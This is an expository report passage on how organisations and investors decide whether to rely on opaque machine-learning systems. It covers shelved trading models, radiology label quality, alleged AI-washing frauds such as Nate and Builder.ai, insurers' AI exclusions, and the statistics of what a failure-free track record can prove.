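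A developer at a large British hedge fund told Hansen and Borch about a model that was "the best we had ever done". It had performed well in backtests (trials on past market data) for ten years, but senior management would not trade on it because nobody could explain where its predictions came from. Hansen and Borch add that the investment companies Man Group and BlackRock also shelved models they found too opaque.

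The managers had good reason to be cautious, because a complex model can fit accidents in past prices as closely as it fits lasting patterns. This is called overfitting, and 12 of the 45 machine learning users whom Hansen and Borch interviewed raised it as a problem. Developers usually test for it on data kept out of training, but a fund that tries many models and keeps the one with the best backtest will tend to pick a lucky one. Managers have a further check if they understand why a pattern exists. For instance, if a model buys shares that large funds are forced to sell, managers can see why the sellers would accept a low price and can notice when the forced selling stops.

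However, people in finance can invent a convincing reason for almost any result, as some admitted in the interviews described earlier, so a model with a convincing explanation may be no safer than one without. The hedge fund could also have run a trial like the director's pilot, trading the model with a small sum and a limit on losses. Because it did not, nobody can tell whether its managers avoided a disaster or gave up years of profit.

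Managers may also want an explanation for their own protection. If a strategy loses money, managers who know its rationale can tell clients what went wrong, while those who used an opaque model can say only that it used to work. A former portfolio manager told Hansen and Borch that asset management firms in particular "will need to understand how you got to that answer".

### Uncertainty absorption

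Senior managers seldom examine the evidence about a model themselves. They receive someone else's conclusion. In *Organizations*, a 1958 book on how firms make decisions, James March and Herbert Simon described how people absorb uncertainty when they pass on their conclusions without the evidence behind them. The recipient can check whether the message is consistent with itself and with other reports. Beyond that, March and Simon wrote in a passage quoted by Hansen and Borch, the recipient must rely on "confidence in the source" and on knowing the source's biases.

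Suppose a developer at a bank finds that a lending model is good on average but unreliable for self-employed applicants. Her test report gives the average and includes a paragraph about the self-employed. The head of credit's paper for the risk committee gives the average and notes that testing is complete. The board then receives a list of 60 models with a green mark beside this one. Nobody has lied, and each summary suits its reader, but neither the committee nor the board has been told about the problem with self-employed applicants. A director who wants to know whether the model is sound can do little more than decide whether to trust the head of credit's judgement.

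Organisations need summaries of test results, because no board could read the full results for 60 models. But the people who write these summaries gain power, as March and Simon observed, because others base their decisions on what they write. The writers may also want the model approved.

At the company that Passi and Jackson studied, business teams sometimes assumed results were correct because a senior analyst or scientist had produced them. Data scientists trusted data more when it came from business analysts than from data engineers. A good reputation is evidence when it rests on past work that somebody checked, but it is mainly evidence about models similar to the ones in that work.

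A manager who doubts an analyst's conclusion can ask to see the working, but an opaque model adds a conclusion that nobody can check in this way. Hansen and Borch suggest that some of the power March and Simon described is therefore moving from people to machines, but this understates how much people still decide. A data scientist chose to delete the borderline cases from the lending data, and a manager who heard only the figure of 76% would not have known they were missing.

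The history of the data can disappear in the same way. Veale (2017), in *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, interviewed 27 people, mainly public servants and contractors, who worked on machine learning for public bodies in five countries. One interviewee built models for a regional police department. After a tip-off, the police had looked for human trafficking at car washes, which they had hardly investigated before. The cases they found went into the data, and the model then rated car washes as very high risk. The modeller said they had in effect built a model "that tell[s] us where car washes are", and that this was hard to explain to people higher up. A senior officer who saw only the map would think it showed where trafficking happens.

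### High scores that rested on doubtful labels

The reliability of a published accuracy score depends on the answers that the developers counted as correct, which they call "ground truth". MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* gives the example of a hiring tool that learns from past candidates, each labelled "good candidate" or "not a good candidate". Before relying on such a tool's accuracy score, a manager should ask who decided which candidates were good, and how.

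For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months in 2019 in the radiology department of a large American hospital, where they watched managers eventually face this question. The 23 managers were assessing AI tools, five of which the study followed closely. Most were practising radiologists, so they understood the work far better than a typical executive would.

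At first the managers concentrated on a score called the AUC, which is the probability that a tool rates a randomly chosen scan with a disease as more suspicious than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1. The managers also looked at the qualifications of the experts who had labelled the scans. Both satisfied them, but when they tried the five tools on the hospital's own cases, all five did worse than they had expected. One manager called the brain tumour tool's work "atrocious" because it had marked half the scalp and irrelevant parts of the brain.

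| Tool | Developers' reported score | Basis of the developers' labels | After the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists' opinions | Went forward |
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 (match with experts' outlines) | One expert's outline, revised by a specialist | Went forward |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the disease | Four radiologists' diagnoses | Went forward |
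| Breast cancer, from mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies | Unclear |
| Breast cancer, from ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies, or a diagnosis at one-year follow-up | Unclear |

When the managers looked for the cause, they began to doubt the labels. Radiologists often disagree about the same scan, and several accepted methods for estimating bone age or outlining a tumour give different answers. Studies estimate that diagnostic errors occur in 10% to 20% of cases. The managers also discovered that radiologists in the mammogram tool's study had not looked at patients' earlier scans, though they always would in practice.

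Wrong labels can make a tool look better or worse than it is. If 10 of 100 scans have the wrong label, a perfect tool will agree with only 90 labels and score 90%. A tool that has learned to copy the experts, including their mistakes, will score 100% despite being right about only 90 scans.

The hospital's pilots had much the same weakness, since the managers compared most of the tools' answers with the opinions of one or two of their own radiologists. A disappointing pilot could mean that the tool was poor, that the hospital's experts followed a different method from the developers', or that the experts were wrong. One manager admitted having no idea how good those experts were. The director's "explicit verification" works for churn because a customer either cancels or stays, but no later event shows whether the tool or the radiologist was right about a patient's bone age.

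Surprisingly, the two tools whose developers had used the strongest labels were the ones that stalled. The managers' decisions depended mainly on what each tool was for. The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists read X-rays, so wrongly marking a case as urgent did little harm. The department chair had also already approved that tool. The breast tools offered no clear benefit to offset their errors, and the ultrasound tool took extra time to use.

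A manager called the existing method for brain tumours "horrible" and said that "almost anything would be an improvement". This is the weakest of the arguments, because without a reliable standard nobody could tell whether the tool was an improvement. The managers also hoped that the bone age and brain tumour tools would save time, but the pilots had not measured whether they did.

### Choosing simpler models to win acceptance

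Organisations can also avoid the problem by building a model simple enough for their managers to accept. The heads of analytics at two tax agencies told Veale that their staff could build neural networks but often chose simpler methods, because colleagues were more willing to adopt a model whose logic someone could explain to them. Many of the models put into use were logistic regressions, which give each input a single weight, or random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

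A random forest is hard to follow, so "explainable" sometimes meant only that people could see the model's inputs. One contractor built a random forest for a city's police to score gang members' risk of involvement in knife crime. The contractor began with 18,000 variables and cut them to 200, then 20, then 8. The contractor and the police had agreed beforehand on a target of about 75% accuracy, which removed the temptation to add variables for a slightly better score. A police commander can read a list of eight variables and object to any of them, but the list does not show how the forest combines them. The contractor also showed clients how much accuracy they would gain by including sensitive characteristics, and let them decide.

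We do not know how much accuracy these bodies gave up. They may have given up none, because a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one. The greater danger is that managers will accept only models whose outputs match their staff's judgement. A modeller at a justice ministry warned that tying a system to professional judgement can mean people use it only when it "aligns with the intuition of the user". Staff would then ignore the system when their own judgement is wrong, which is when it would help most.

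Managers sometimes prefer to withhold an explanation from operators. One tax agency told its auditors what its model was trying to predict and for which kinds of business, but withheld the risk indicators for individual cases because it feared that auditors would investigate according to their own idea of the model instead of its results. This may have kept the auditors' checks more independent, but it also left the auditors less able to notice when the model had flagged a business for a bad reason.

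### What managers say about trusting AI

The fieldwork above mostly dates from 2016 to 2020, before chatbots became common at work, and recent surveys suggest that many managers have since become comfortable with AI. In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 American office workers who used AI in their jobs at companies with at least 100 employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of other staff. The sample included only 503 executives, so the small gap between executives and managers could easily be due to chance, but the gap between both groups and other staff is too large to be explained that way.

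Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, thinks the explanation lies partly in the work people do. Leaders often need a summary or a high-level answer, which AI does well, while their staff deal with details where its mistakes are visible. He also points to the pressure on executives to have answers quickly. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them. Executives may also have been thinking of different kinds of decisions when they answered, and trusting AI over oneself is more sensible on an unfamiliar point of tax law than on whom to promote.

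Peck notes that the survey measured how much people say they trust AI, not whether they follow its advice when a decision matters. The questions were also about AI in general. An executive who happily takes a chatbot's advice might still refuse to let an unexplained model set the company's prices, because the chatbot gives reasons in fluent sentences, though they may not be the real ones, and the executive can ignore any answer.

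People sometimes use AI outputs they don't trust. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that 81% of executives said they always or usually checked AI's facts before using its output, compared with 71% of workers. Yet executives were also 3.3 times as likely as workers to use outputs they doubted. Elliott attributes this to executives being less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. If so, their greater willingness to use doubtful outputs does not come from knowing better when AI is right.

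Companies that sell automation have paid for other surveys, and the results depend heavily on the question. In *Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents*, Lichtenberg (2025) reports that 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own. In a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, described in Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026), 66% said they trusted agents, without the words "fully" or "core". Nearly 90% of respondents said that agents already played some part in their organisation's decisions, so at least one in five worked in an organisation that used agents this way but did not say they trusted them.

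## What do investors rely on when they fund systems they cannot inspect?

Investors mostly rely on past returns or sales, the reputation of the people in charge, and the fact that others have already invested. Much of their evidence comes from the people seeking the investment. Investors seldom examine the model itself, and most would learn little from its weights if they did.

How much an investor loses from a faulty model depends on what the investor has bought. A pension fund that invests in a hedge fund run by a trading model shares the model's losses as they happen. A venture capital firm that buys shares in a start-up depends only partly on the start-up's model. The start-up may run out of cash despite having an excellent model, or the firm may sell its shares at a profit before anyone discovers that the model is poor.

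| Substitute for inspection | Client of a trading fund | Investor in an AI company | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past results | Returns after fees | Revenue and its growth | Luck or a rising market can produce good returns; revenue can grow while the model fails, or can be false |
| Reputation | The managers' earlier funds | The founder's career and awards | Past success may have had nothing to do with this model |
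| Other investors | The size of the fund | The names of earlier backers | The others may have copied one another |
| Audits | Confirmation that the assets exist | Confirmation of the accounts | Auditors of accounts do not usually test the model, and managers can lie to them |
| Demonstrations | Backtests | A trial of the product | The seller chooses what to show and can secretly help the system along |

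Other investors' commitments seem persuasive because each investor appears to have checked the start-up independently. Suppose a start-up is as likely to be good as bad, and an investor who studies it reaches the right verdict 70% of the time. If five investors study it independently and all approve, the odds that it is good are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If one investor studied it and the other four copied, the odds are only 7 to 3, but an outsider who sees only the five names can't tell the two cases apart.

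Copying can also be safer for the person who does it. In *Organizational Ignorance*, a study of trading firms, Lange (2016) summarises research suggesting that financial analysts follow the majority, even against their own information, when employers judge them relative to their peers.

### Man Group's shelved model

Man Group, one of the investment companies that had shelved a model for being too opaque, later traded it with clients' money. According to Bloomberg's *The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI* (2017), engineers at AHL, the company's technology-centred unit, built a system around 2012 that found profitable strategies by itself. It performed very well in simulations, but the engineers could not explain its trades. Man Group usually moved promising ideas from testing to real trading within weeks, but it kept this one in testing until 2014.

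Luke Ellis, then on the executive committee and later chief executive, believed that "I can't tell you why" would never satisfy clients when the company inevitably lost some of their money. Concern about their reaction delayed the model before it had lost them any money.

In 2014 a senior portfolio manager, Nick Granger, gave the system a small amount of money from a portfolio he ran. It made a profit, so he gave it more, then more again. The British hedge fund described earlier could have run the same kind of limited trial on its own best model. Man AHL also did preliminary tests of new models with seed capital set aside for research, according to *Man AHL investors profit from artificial intelligence* (2016).

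By 2015 AI was contributing roughly half the profits of the AHL Dimension Programme, one of Man Group's biggest funds, while managing only a small proportion of its assets. If that proportion were 10%, for illustration, each dollar the AI managed would have earned nine times as much as each dollar elsewhere in the fund. But the AI's share of profits can also be large because the fund's other strategies did badly. If the AI makes $10 million, some other strategies make $40 million and the rest lose $30 million, the AI has produced half of the fund's $20 million profit. The profit share also comes from a single year. Man Group declined to comment to Bloomberg on the performance of its funds.

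According to Bloomberg, the clients Ellis had worried about "rushed to join". By 2017 four Man Group funds that used AI managed a total of $12.3 billion. AHL Dimension had more than quintupled in size since the start of 2014, to $5.1 billion. It returned almost 15% in the three years to June 2017, so most of its growth must have come from new money rather than trading profits.

Ellis seems to have misjudged what clients would accept, at least while the fund was making money. He had feared their questions after a loss, but according to Bloomberg, the system was profitable at every stage of Granger's trial. Clients who tolerate unexplained gains may still leave after a loss that nobody can explain. The fund's clients were also buying the safeguards around the model. Man Group's engineers limited how much the system could stake, a person examined unusual trades before the company executed them,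 and a separate tool helped engineers study why the AI had made certain decisions.

It is also unclear how opaque the clients thought the system was. IBTimes UK's *Hedge fund firm Man AHL cuts through the noise around machine learning* reports that Anthony Ledford, Man AHL's chief scientist, considered it important to tell people that this was not some "magic black box". Ellis told Bloomberg that if you know exactly what a system is doing and why, it is not machine learning, and that "you have to trust the process". A client who heard only Ledford might have invested believing that the company understood the system better than Ellis suggested.

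### Whether investors prefer algorithm-run funds

Clients withdrew $112 billion from hedge funds in 2016, and the only part of the industry that grew was quantitative funds, which choose trades by computer, according to Bloomberg. This is weak evidence that investors were comfortable with opaque systems, because many quantitative funds follow rules that people wrote and can explain.

Lower fees may have been part of what attracted investors. Some new AI funds charged 1% of the money invested and 10% of the profits, half as much as a typical hedge fund. On $100 million that earned $10 million in a year, a client would pay about $2 million instead of $4 million. A client might have chosen one of these funds for its fees without having any opinion about algorithms.

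Investors had little reason to rush into funds that used AI, judging by their returns. An index of 12 such funds, kept by the research firm Eurekahedge, had done slightly better than hedge funds as a whole but had not beaten the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since 2011. Twelve funds are too few to represent an industry, and such an index can overstate returns if failed funds drop out of it.

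Granger thought that people found algorithms hard to trust, and he cited research on algorithm aversion, in which people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err. Fund clients rarely see individual mistakes, because a monthly return combines good trades with bad ones. This may be why clients could be more relaxed than professionals. Asset managers limited their use of deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, because its inner workings were unclear, according to WatersTechnology's *Fund Houses Get Picky Over Where to Use Machine Learning*.

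A direct test would show investors identical past returns, tell half of them that a person had made the trades and the other half that an unexplained model had, and compare how much each group invested. Researchers cannot use the movement of money between real funds to separate the effect of opacity from the effects of fees, fashion and performance.

### Secrecy as a business asset

A trading firm has a good reason not to let investors inspect its system, because anyone who understands a profitable strategy can copy it. Lange visited five high-frequency trading firms, which use computers to make many very fast trades. Her visits lasted from a few hours to six weeks, and she also interviewed 82 traders and other people in the industry. The firms she describes traded with their own money, so their secrecy was meant to protect them against competitors and their own staff, not to hide anything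 from clients.

When Lange sat with traders at their desks, they answered many of her questions with "That I don't know". She first suspected that they were not allowed to tell her, but a lawyer who advised such firms explained that they might really not know, because the firms divided the work so that nobody could leave with a complete strategy. One trader might devise the strategy and describe parts of it to several developers, each of whom wrote some of the code. Another team controlled the firm's risk. One chief executive told her that he could "silo, using code passes, each of the individuals". Many traders had also fitted filters so that neighbours could not read their screens.

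The firms preferred this arrangement to legal contracts. The lawyer said that theft is difficult to prove and that by the time a firm has proved it, a competitor is already using the strategy. The firms often guarded the technology for carrying out a trading idea faster than others more closely than the idea itself. Traders tried to learn about this technology in job interviews by asking candidates what services and types of order their current employers used.

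Dividing the knowledge meant that developers learned less from one another, and one trader compared the work to doing a jigsaw without the picture. A partner at a trading technology supplier said that in some cases even the head of trading did not know what an algorithm was doing. People had written these algorithms, so an employee with access to all the code could in principle have understood them. The firms had created much of the opacity on purpose, by keeping secrets from the people who ran the system.

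An honest firm and a dishonest one can give investors the same reason for refusing inspection. A fund that published its strategy could lose the profits its clients are paying for, so a refusal is not a sign of fraud, but it leaves investors unable to find out whether the strategy exists. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, found that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, had advertised AI abilities they did not have. *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the advisers settled in March 2024 without admitting or denying the findings, and paid $225,000 and $175,000 respectively.

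### Nate and the staged demonstrations

Albert Saniger, founder of the American start-up Nate, told investors that its shopping app used AI to complete purchases on retailers' websites without human help. He raised over $42 million. In a civil complaint, the SEC (2025) alleges that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were entering the orders by hand. Saniger denies the criminal charges prosecutors have brought over the same conduct, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

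In February 2020, an employee of a venture capital fund that was vetting the company asked Saniger how often a human needed to get involved. He replied that automation succeeded in 93% to 97% of cases, and in over 99% for the company's target customers. The SEC alleges that workers were completing virtually every order manually at the time. The fund invested $4 million five weeks later.

The same employee had tried the app, and the purchase went through. The complaint alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations so that test purchases would succeed. It also alleges that he gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those people's orders promptly.

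One successful order could not have shown whether Nate used a model or hidden workers, because orders placed either way look much the same. Saniger had told another fund that the average order took ten seconds to process. An investor could have run a better test by placing several hundred small orders at once, from accounts that Nate could not connect with any investor, and timing them. Human workers in a call centre would soon have fallen behind with that many orders.

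Saniger also restricted employees' access to the dashboard that displayed Nate's automation rate and told them that the data were a "trade secret", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. An honest trading firm would give the same explanation. In June 2021 an employee who worked on automation messaged Saniger that the rate was "essentially zero". That month Nate completed a funding round of about $34 million.

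The first fund put another $5.4 million into that round. The SEC alleges that Saniger had never corrected what he told the fund in 2020, but new investors could easily have taken its reinvestment as a sign that it was satisfied after watching the company for a year. The app began to complete a significant share of orders without manual work only after the round had closed, and it did so using bots, simpler programs that worked only on the websites they had been trained for. Investors lost confidence after a news article in June 2022 cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. The company could not raise more money and closed in January 2023.

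Prosecutors have charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and is free on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims* (2025). In June 2026 Quinn Emanuel reported that the court had set a status conference for 5 November 2026. The firm considers this the first case over claims about AI to move towards a trial instead of a settlement.

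According to the government, Nate had no working model for its investors to misjudge. The number they needed was simple, and several employees knew it. The same was true at Kubient, an advertising technology company whose IPO documents contained fabricated results for its AI fraud detector. Its former chief executive, whom the SEC also accused of lying to auditors, pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

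Cases like these give companies a reason to be careful with figures about what their AI can do, but less reason to tell investors how little anyone understands a system that works. In the cases that Quinn Emanuel surveys, the authorities objected to claims about abilities that the product lacked or achieved by undisclosed means. None of the cases depended on whether a company had admitted that it could not explain its model.

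### Builder.ai and the sales figures

Builder.ai, a British start-up that helped businesses create apps, had a working product but still misled the people who financed it. In 2024 it gave lenders a sales forecast of $220 million for the year but later disclosed that the actual figure was about $50 million, according to people familiar with the matter interviewed for Sun's *Startup Builder.ai overestimated sales by 300% to key creditors*. The board became concerned in December 2024, when the founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, asked for more money soon after the loan. A new check put sales at nearly $100 million, and an independent auditor later halved that estimate. The lenders seized about $37 million, most of the company's cash, and in May 2025 the company announced that it was entering insolvency.

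Investors had valued Builder.ai at about $1.5 billion, and its backers included Microsoft, the Qatar Investment Authority and the World Bank's investment arm. These names reassured some of the company's own engineers, who were better placed than most outsiders to notice problems. Former engineers told The Pragmatic Engineer, for *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*, that they had seen no warning signs. One had trusted the leadership because Duggal had recently won an Ernst & Young entrepreneur of the year award. The engineers could see that their code worked, but this gave them no information about the company's sales.

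About 15 engineers at Builder.ai built a real code generator on top of other companies' language models. The company also employed between 500 and 1,000 outside developers and openly sold their work as a service. After it collapsed, many people came to believe that its AI had been 700 Indian engineers in disguise. The Pragmatic Engineer repeated this claim but withdrew it after talking to former staff. The public's distrust was therefore based on evidence as poor as the evidence behind the earlier trust in the company.

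Sales figures can also mislead when the invoices behind them are real. If two companies bill each other for $10 million, both can report $10 million in sales although neither has gained any money. Storyboard18's *Builder.ai accused of faking millions in sales through Dailyhunt-owner VerSe dealings* describes allegations that Builder.ai and an Indian technology company, VerSe, exchanged nearly equal sums this way. VerSe's co-founder called the allegations "baseless and false" and said the company had never paid for services it did not receive.

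Manhattan prosecutors subpoenaed some current and former Builder.ai staff days before the company declared insolvency (Combs, 2025). No American charges had been reported by April 2026, according to Laffaz's *India's ED Files Criminal Complaint Against Builder.ai Founder Sachin Dev Duggal* (2026). The criminal complaint in India concerns money that Duggal allegedly received through an earlier venture, not Builder.ai's sales. A court had yet to accept the complaint, and Duggal's representative called the charges baseless.

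Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) reports that American prosecutors unsealed an indictment in April 2026 against the former chief executive and finance chief of iLearningEngines, another AI company. The two are accused of deceiving investors and lenders about the company's financial condition. An investor who had thoroughly tested its AI education platform could still have lost money if the accounts were false.

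### Insurers that tried to exclude AI

AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion covered any claim resulting from any use of AI. AIG told Illinois regulators that it expected claims over generative AI to increase.

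Insurers were worried about "systemic, correlated losses", according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss. It expects ten claims a year, costing $100 million. If the losses are independent, it will face more than 20 claims in a year less than once every 500 years, so it can set a premium and keep a modest reserve. If all the firms use the same model and it fails for all of them together, the insurer will still pay an average of $100 million a year, but it will pay nothing in most years and owe $10 billion in one year out of 100.

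To set a price, the insurer must know how likely losses are and how many will happen at once. Past claims are a poor guide to either when the technology is new and changes every few months. Opacity makes this worse because nobody can tell from a model's weights which unusual situation would make it fail for every customer at the same time.

The insurers could be cautious and the investors enthusiastic even if they agreed on how reliable the models are, because their possible gains and losses differ. An investor who puts $1 million into each of 20 start-ups can lose everything on 19 of them and still double the total if the last one returns $40 million. An insurer that charges 20 firms $50,000 each will collect at most $1 million, and a single $10 million claim would be ten times that. Venture capitalists can therefore fund a system without trusting it, even when they expect it to fail.

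The exclusions were also less widespread than headlines suggested. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes most of them as nearly absolute in scope but not yet standard in the market. In April 2026 the law firm Jones Day (2026) advised companies to negotiate the exclusions away when renewing a policy, or to remove vague phrases such as "arising out of" AI. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should instead encourage companies to manage the risks.

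Shareholders bear the losses that a company's insurance does not cover. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article warns that directors may wrongly believe they are covered. Investors who take a company's insurance as a sign that someone has assessed its AI may be relying on a policy that excludes AI.

### How investors' expectations reach managers

Investors influence how companies use models even when they know nothing about them. At Man Group, managers delayed a model because they expected questions from clients. More often, pressure from investors leads companies to use a system sooner. A chief executive who has told shareholders that AI will cut the cost of lending by a fifth has to find those savings, and the head of credit may then receive a budget based on the new model working. Her opinion of the model then matters less, because rejecting it would mean explaining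 a missed forecast.

Spending commitments make such forecasts hard to abandon, because a company must pay for a data centre whether or not customers want the services it runs. If the company spends $10 billion on equipment that lasts five years, it needs $2 billion a year to recover the cost, plus enough to pay for electricity and staff. Its managers then have a strong reason to sell AI services quickly and widely. They may still care about reliability, since customers who have bad experiences may leave, but waiting for more tests becomes more expensive.

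Investors can also change their minds abruptly. On 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell about 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion. Shares in Broadcom, another chip company, fell by a similar proportion. A week earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones on many tests. DeepSeek had also reported a very low training cost for the model it built R1 on.

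The fall seems to have reflected worries about the returns on spending much more than worries about the models' reliability. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer expensive chips, or would struggle to charge enough to recover what they had already spent. Disappointing models would also hurt chip makers if they reduced demand, but in this case a model that worked well caused the alarm.

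Reliability affects returns, because customers will not keep paying for a system that often fails them. But a model can work very well and still lose money for its owners if competitors sell something similar for less. A bank that uses a supplier's model therefore learns almost nothing about the model's accuracy from the supplier's share price. The bank also needs to know whether the supplier will still be there to maintain the model, and a falling share price may be a sign that it will not.

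## What can a track record prove about an opaque system?

A track record can show that a system's failure rate is probably below some limit, if the system and the cases it handles stay much the same. The limit is often higher than people expect, even when the record shows no failures.

### The limit after a run without failures

Suppose a bank's lending model has made 1,000 decisions, and staff have checked them all without finding a mistake. The model may be perfect, or it may be imperfect but lucky. If it fails in a share *p* of cases, independently, the chance of *n* correct decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that fails 1% of the time would get through 1,000 decisions without a mistake about once in 23,000 tries, so the bank can rule out that failure rate. It cannot rule out a rate of 0.1%, because a model that fails that often would still have a flawless record 37% of the time.

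Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. For 1,000 clean decisions, the limit is 0.3%. If the bank uses the model for 50,000 decisions a month, an error rate at the limit would mean about 150 mistakes. To lower the limit to five mistakes a month, the bank would need a clean run of 30,000 decisions.

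The 95% confidence attached to this limit means that a model with a failure rate above 0.3% would have had less than a 5% chance of making 1,000 decisions without a mistake. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%. A single mistake in the 1,000 decisions would raise the limit to about 0.47%.

### Rare disasters

The rarer a failure is, the longer a record must be to rule it out. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this to driverless cars. In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars travelling day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

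Those figures apply only if the cars have no failures. If they have some, as Kalra and Paddock expected, the company needs to drive much further.

| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than human drivers', after a run with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
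| The rate is lower than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If self-driving cars were only 5% less deadly than human drivers, confirming it would take 215 billion miles of driving. Safer cars also fail less often, which makes their failure rate harder to measure precisely. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars, and recommended adding simulations, other kinds of testing and pilot schemes.

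Investors face the same problem. A fund's model might earn a small profit in most months but have a 0.5% chance each month of losing nearly everything. About 74% of such funds would get through five years without a disaster. From those sixty months, an investor could conclude only that the monthly risk is probably below 4.9%, a limit almost ten times the true risk.

### What engineers know before testing

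Companies already know something about a car before they put it on the road. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) worked out how much this knowledge could shorten the road test.

Suppose engineers are 90% sure, before any road testing, that their cars are 100 times less deadly than human drivers. To be cautious, Zhao and colleagues treat the remaining 10% as the chance that the cars are very slightly deadlier than human drivers, because among cars that fail the standard, these are the most likely to get through a long test without a death. The odds that the cars are good enough start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, which the cars would reach after 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers were only 10% sure at the start, the odds would start at 1 to 9 and the cars would need 476 million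 miles without a death, considerably more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

Opacity makes it harder to justify starting at 90%. Zhao and colleagues note that engineers cannot yet prove that a machine learning system's design is correct. But they can put simpler safety systems around it, such as a monitor that stops the car, and verify those by conventional methods. A bank could similarly add a fixed rule that no model may approve a loan above a certain size. The 90% is still a judgement, though, and a company eager to launch may set it too high.

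### Independence, change and unnoticed failures

The 3/*n* limit is reliable only if each case is a separate test. Suppose the bank's 1,000 loans came through 20 car dealers, and the model's most likely flaw would affect all of a dealer's customers together. The bank then has closer to 20 tests than 1,000, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 14%. An analyst could search a readable model for the rule that links those customers, but with an opaque model has to guess which cases might fail together.

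Financial data have this weakness in an extreme form. Cohen, Snow and Szpruch (2021), in *Black-box model risk in finance*, point out that firms may hold enormous numbers of detailed price records but usually have only one history to learn from, so they cannot see what would have happened in other circumstances. A trading firm may have billions of prices from the past 20 years, but they cover only two or three market crashes.

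The system and its surroundings also have to stay the same. An options model may have learned only from data collected in a calm market or before new regulations. Cohen and colleagues add that even when the data include turbulent periods, many models favour the common outcome because that keeps overall error low. Such a model can have an excellent average record and still do badly in a crisis.

Software updates can also make a track record less informative. An engineer who changes one part of a conventional program can often show which functions the change could affect, whereas retraining a neural network can alter every weight in it. Failures also lead to updates. Zhao and colleagues observe that a company whose car caused a death would have to redesign the car, which might make the earlier data obsolete.

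Finally, a track record includes only the failures that someone notices. If staff notice only a share *d* of them, the limit becomes 3/(*d* × *n*). For 1,000 apparently clean decisions, the limit is 0.5% if staff notice 60% of failures, and 3% if they notice 10%. Operators often miss errors that look normal, as the experiment with planted coding defects showed. They won't know *d* unless someone runs a similar test or thoroughly rechecks a sample.

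These conditions seldom hold completely. A contributor to a mailing list on system safety argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the calculation is still useful because it gives the best case. If a company's evidence would not support its claim even if every mile counted as relevant, the claim is too strong.

### Choosing the best of many backtests

A trading firm can produce a ten-year backtest in an afternoon. It can also produce thousands and keep only the best, so a lucky result can be mistaken for skill.

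Traders often judge strategies by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a safe interest rate divided by how much the returns vary. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over any decade will differ from zero by chance. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, or about 0.32 over ten years. A single worthless strategy therefore has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a ratio of 1.0 or higher over that period.

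Now suppose the firm tries 1,000 independent, worthless strategies. The largest of 1,000 random draws from a standard normal distribution is, on average, 3.24. The best strategy will therefore show a Sharpe ratio of about 3.24 × 0.32, or 1.0, and look profitable even though it is worthless.

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014). It replaces zero, the usual benchmark for a worthless strategy, with the ratio that the best of *N* worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

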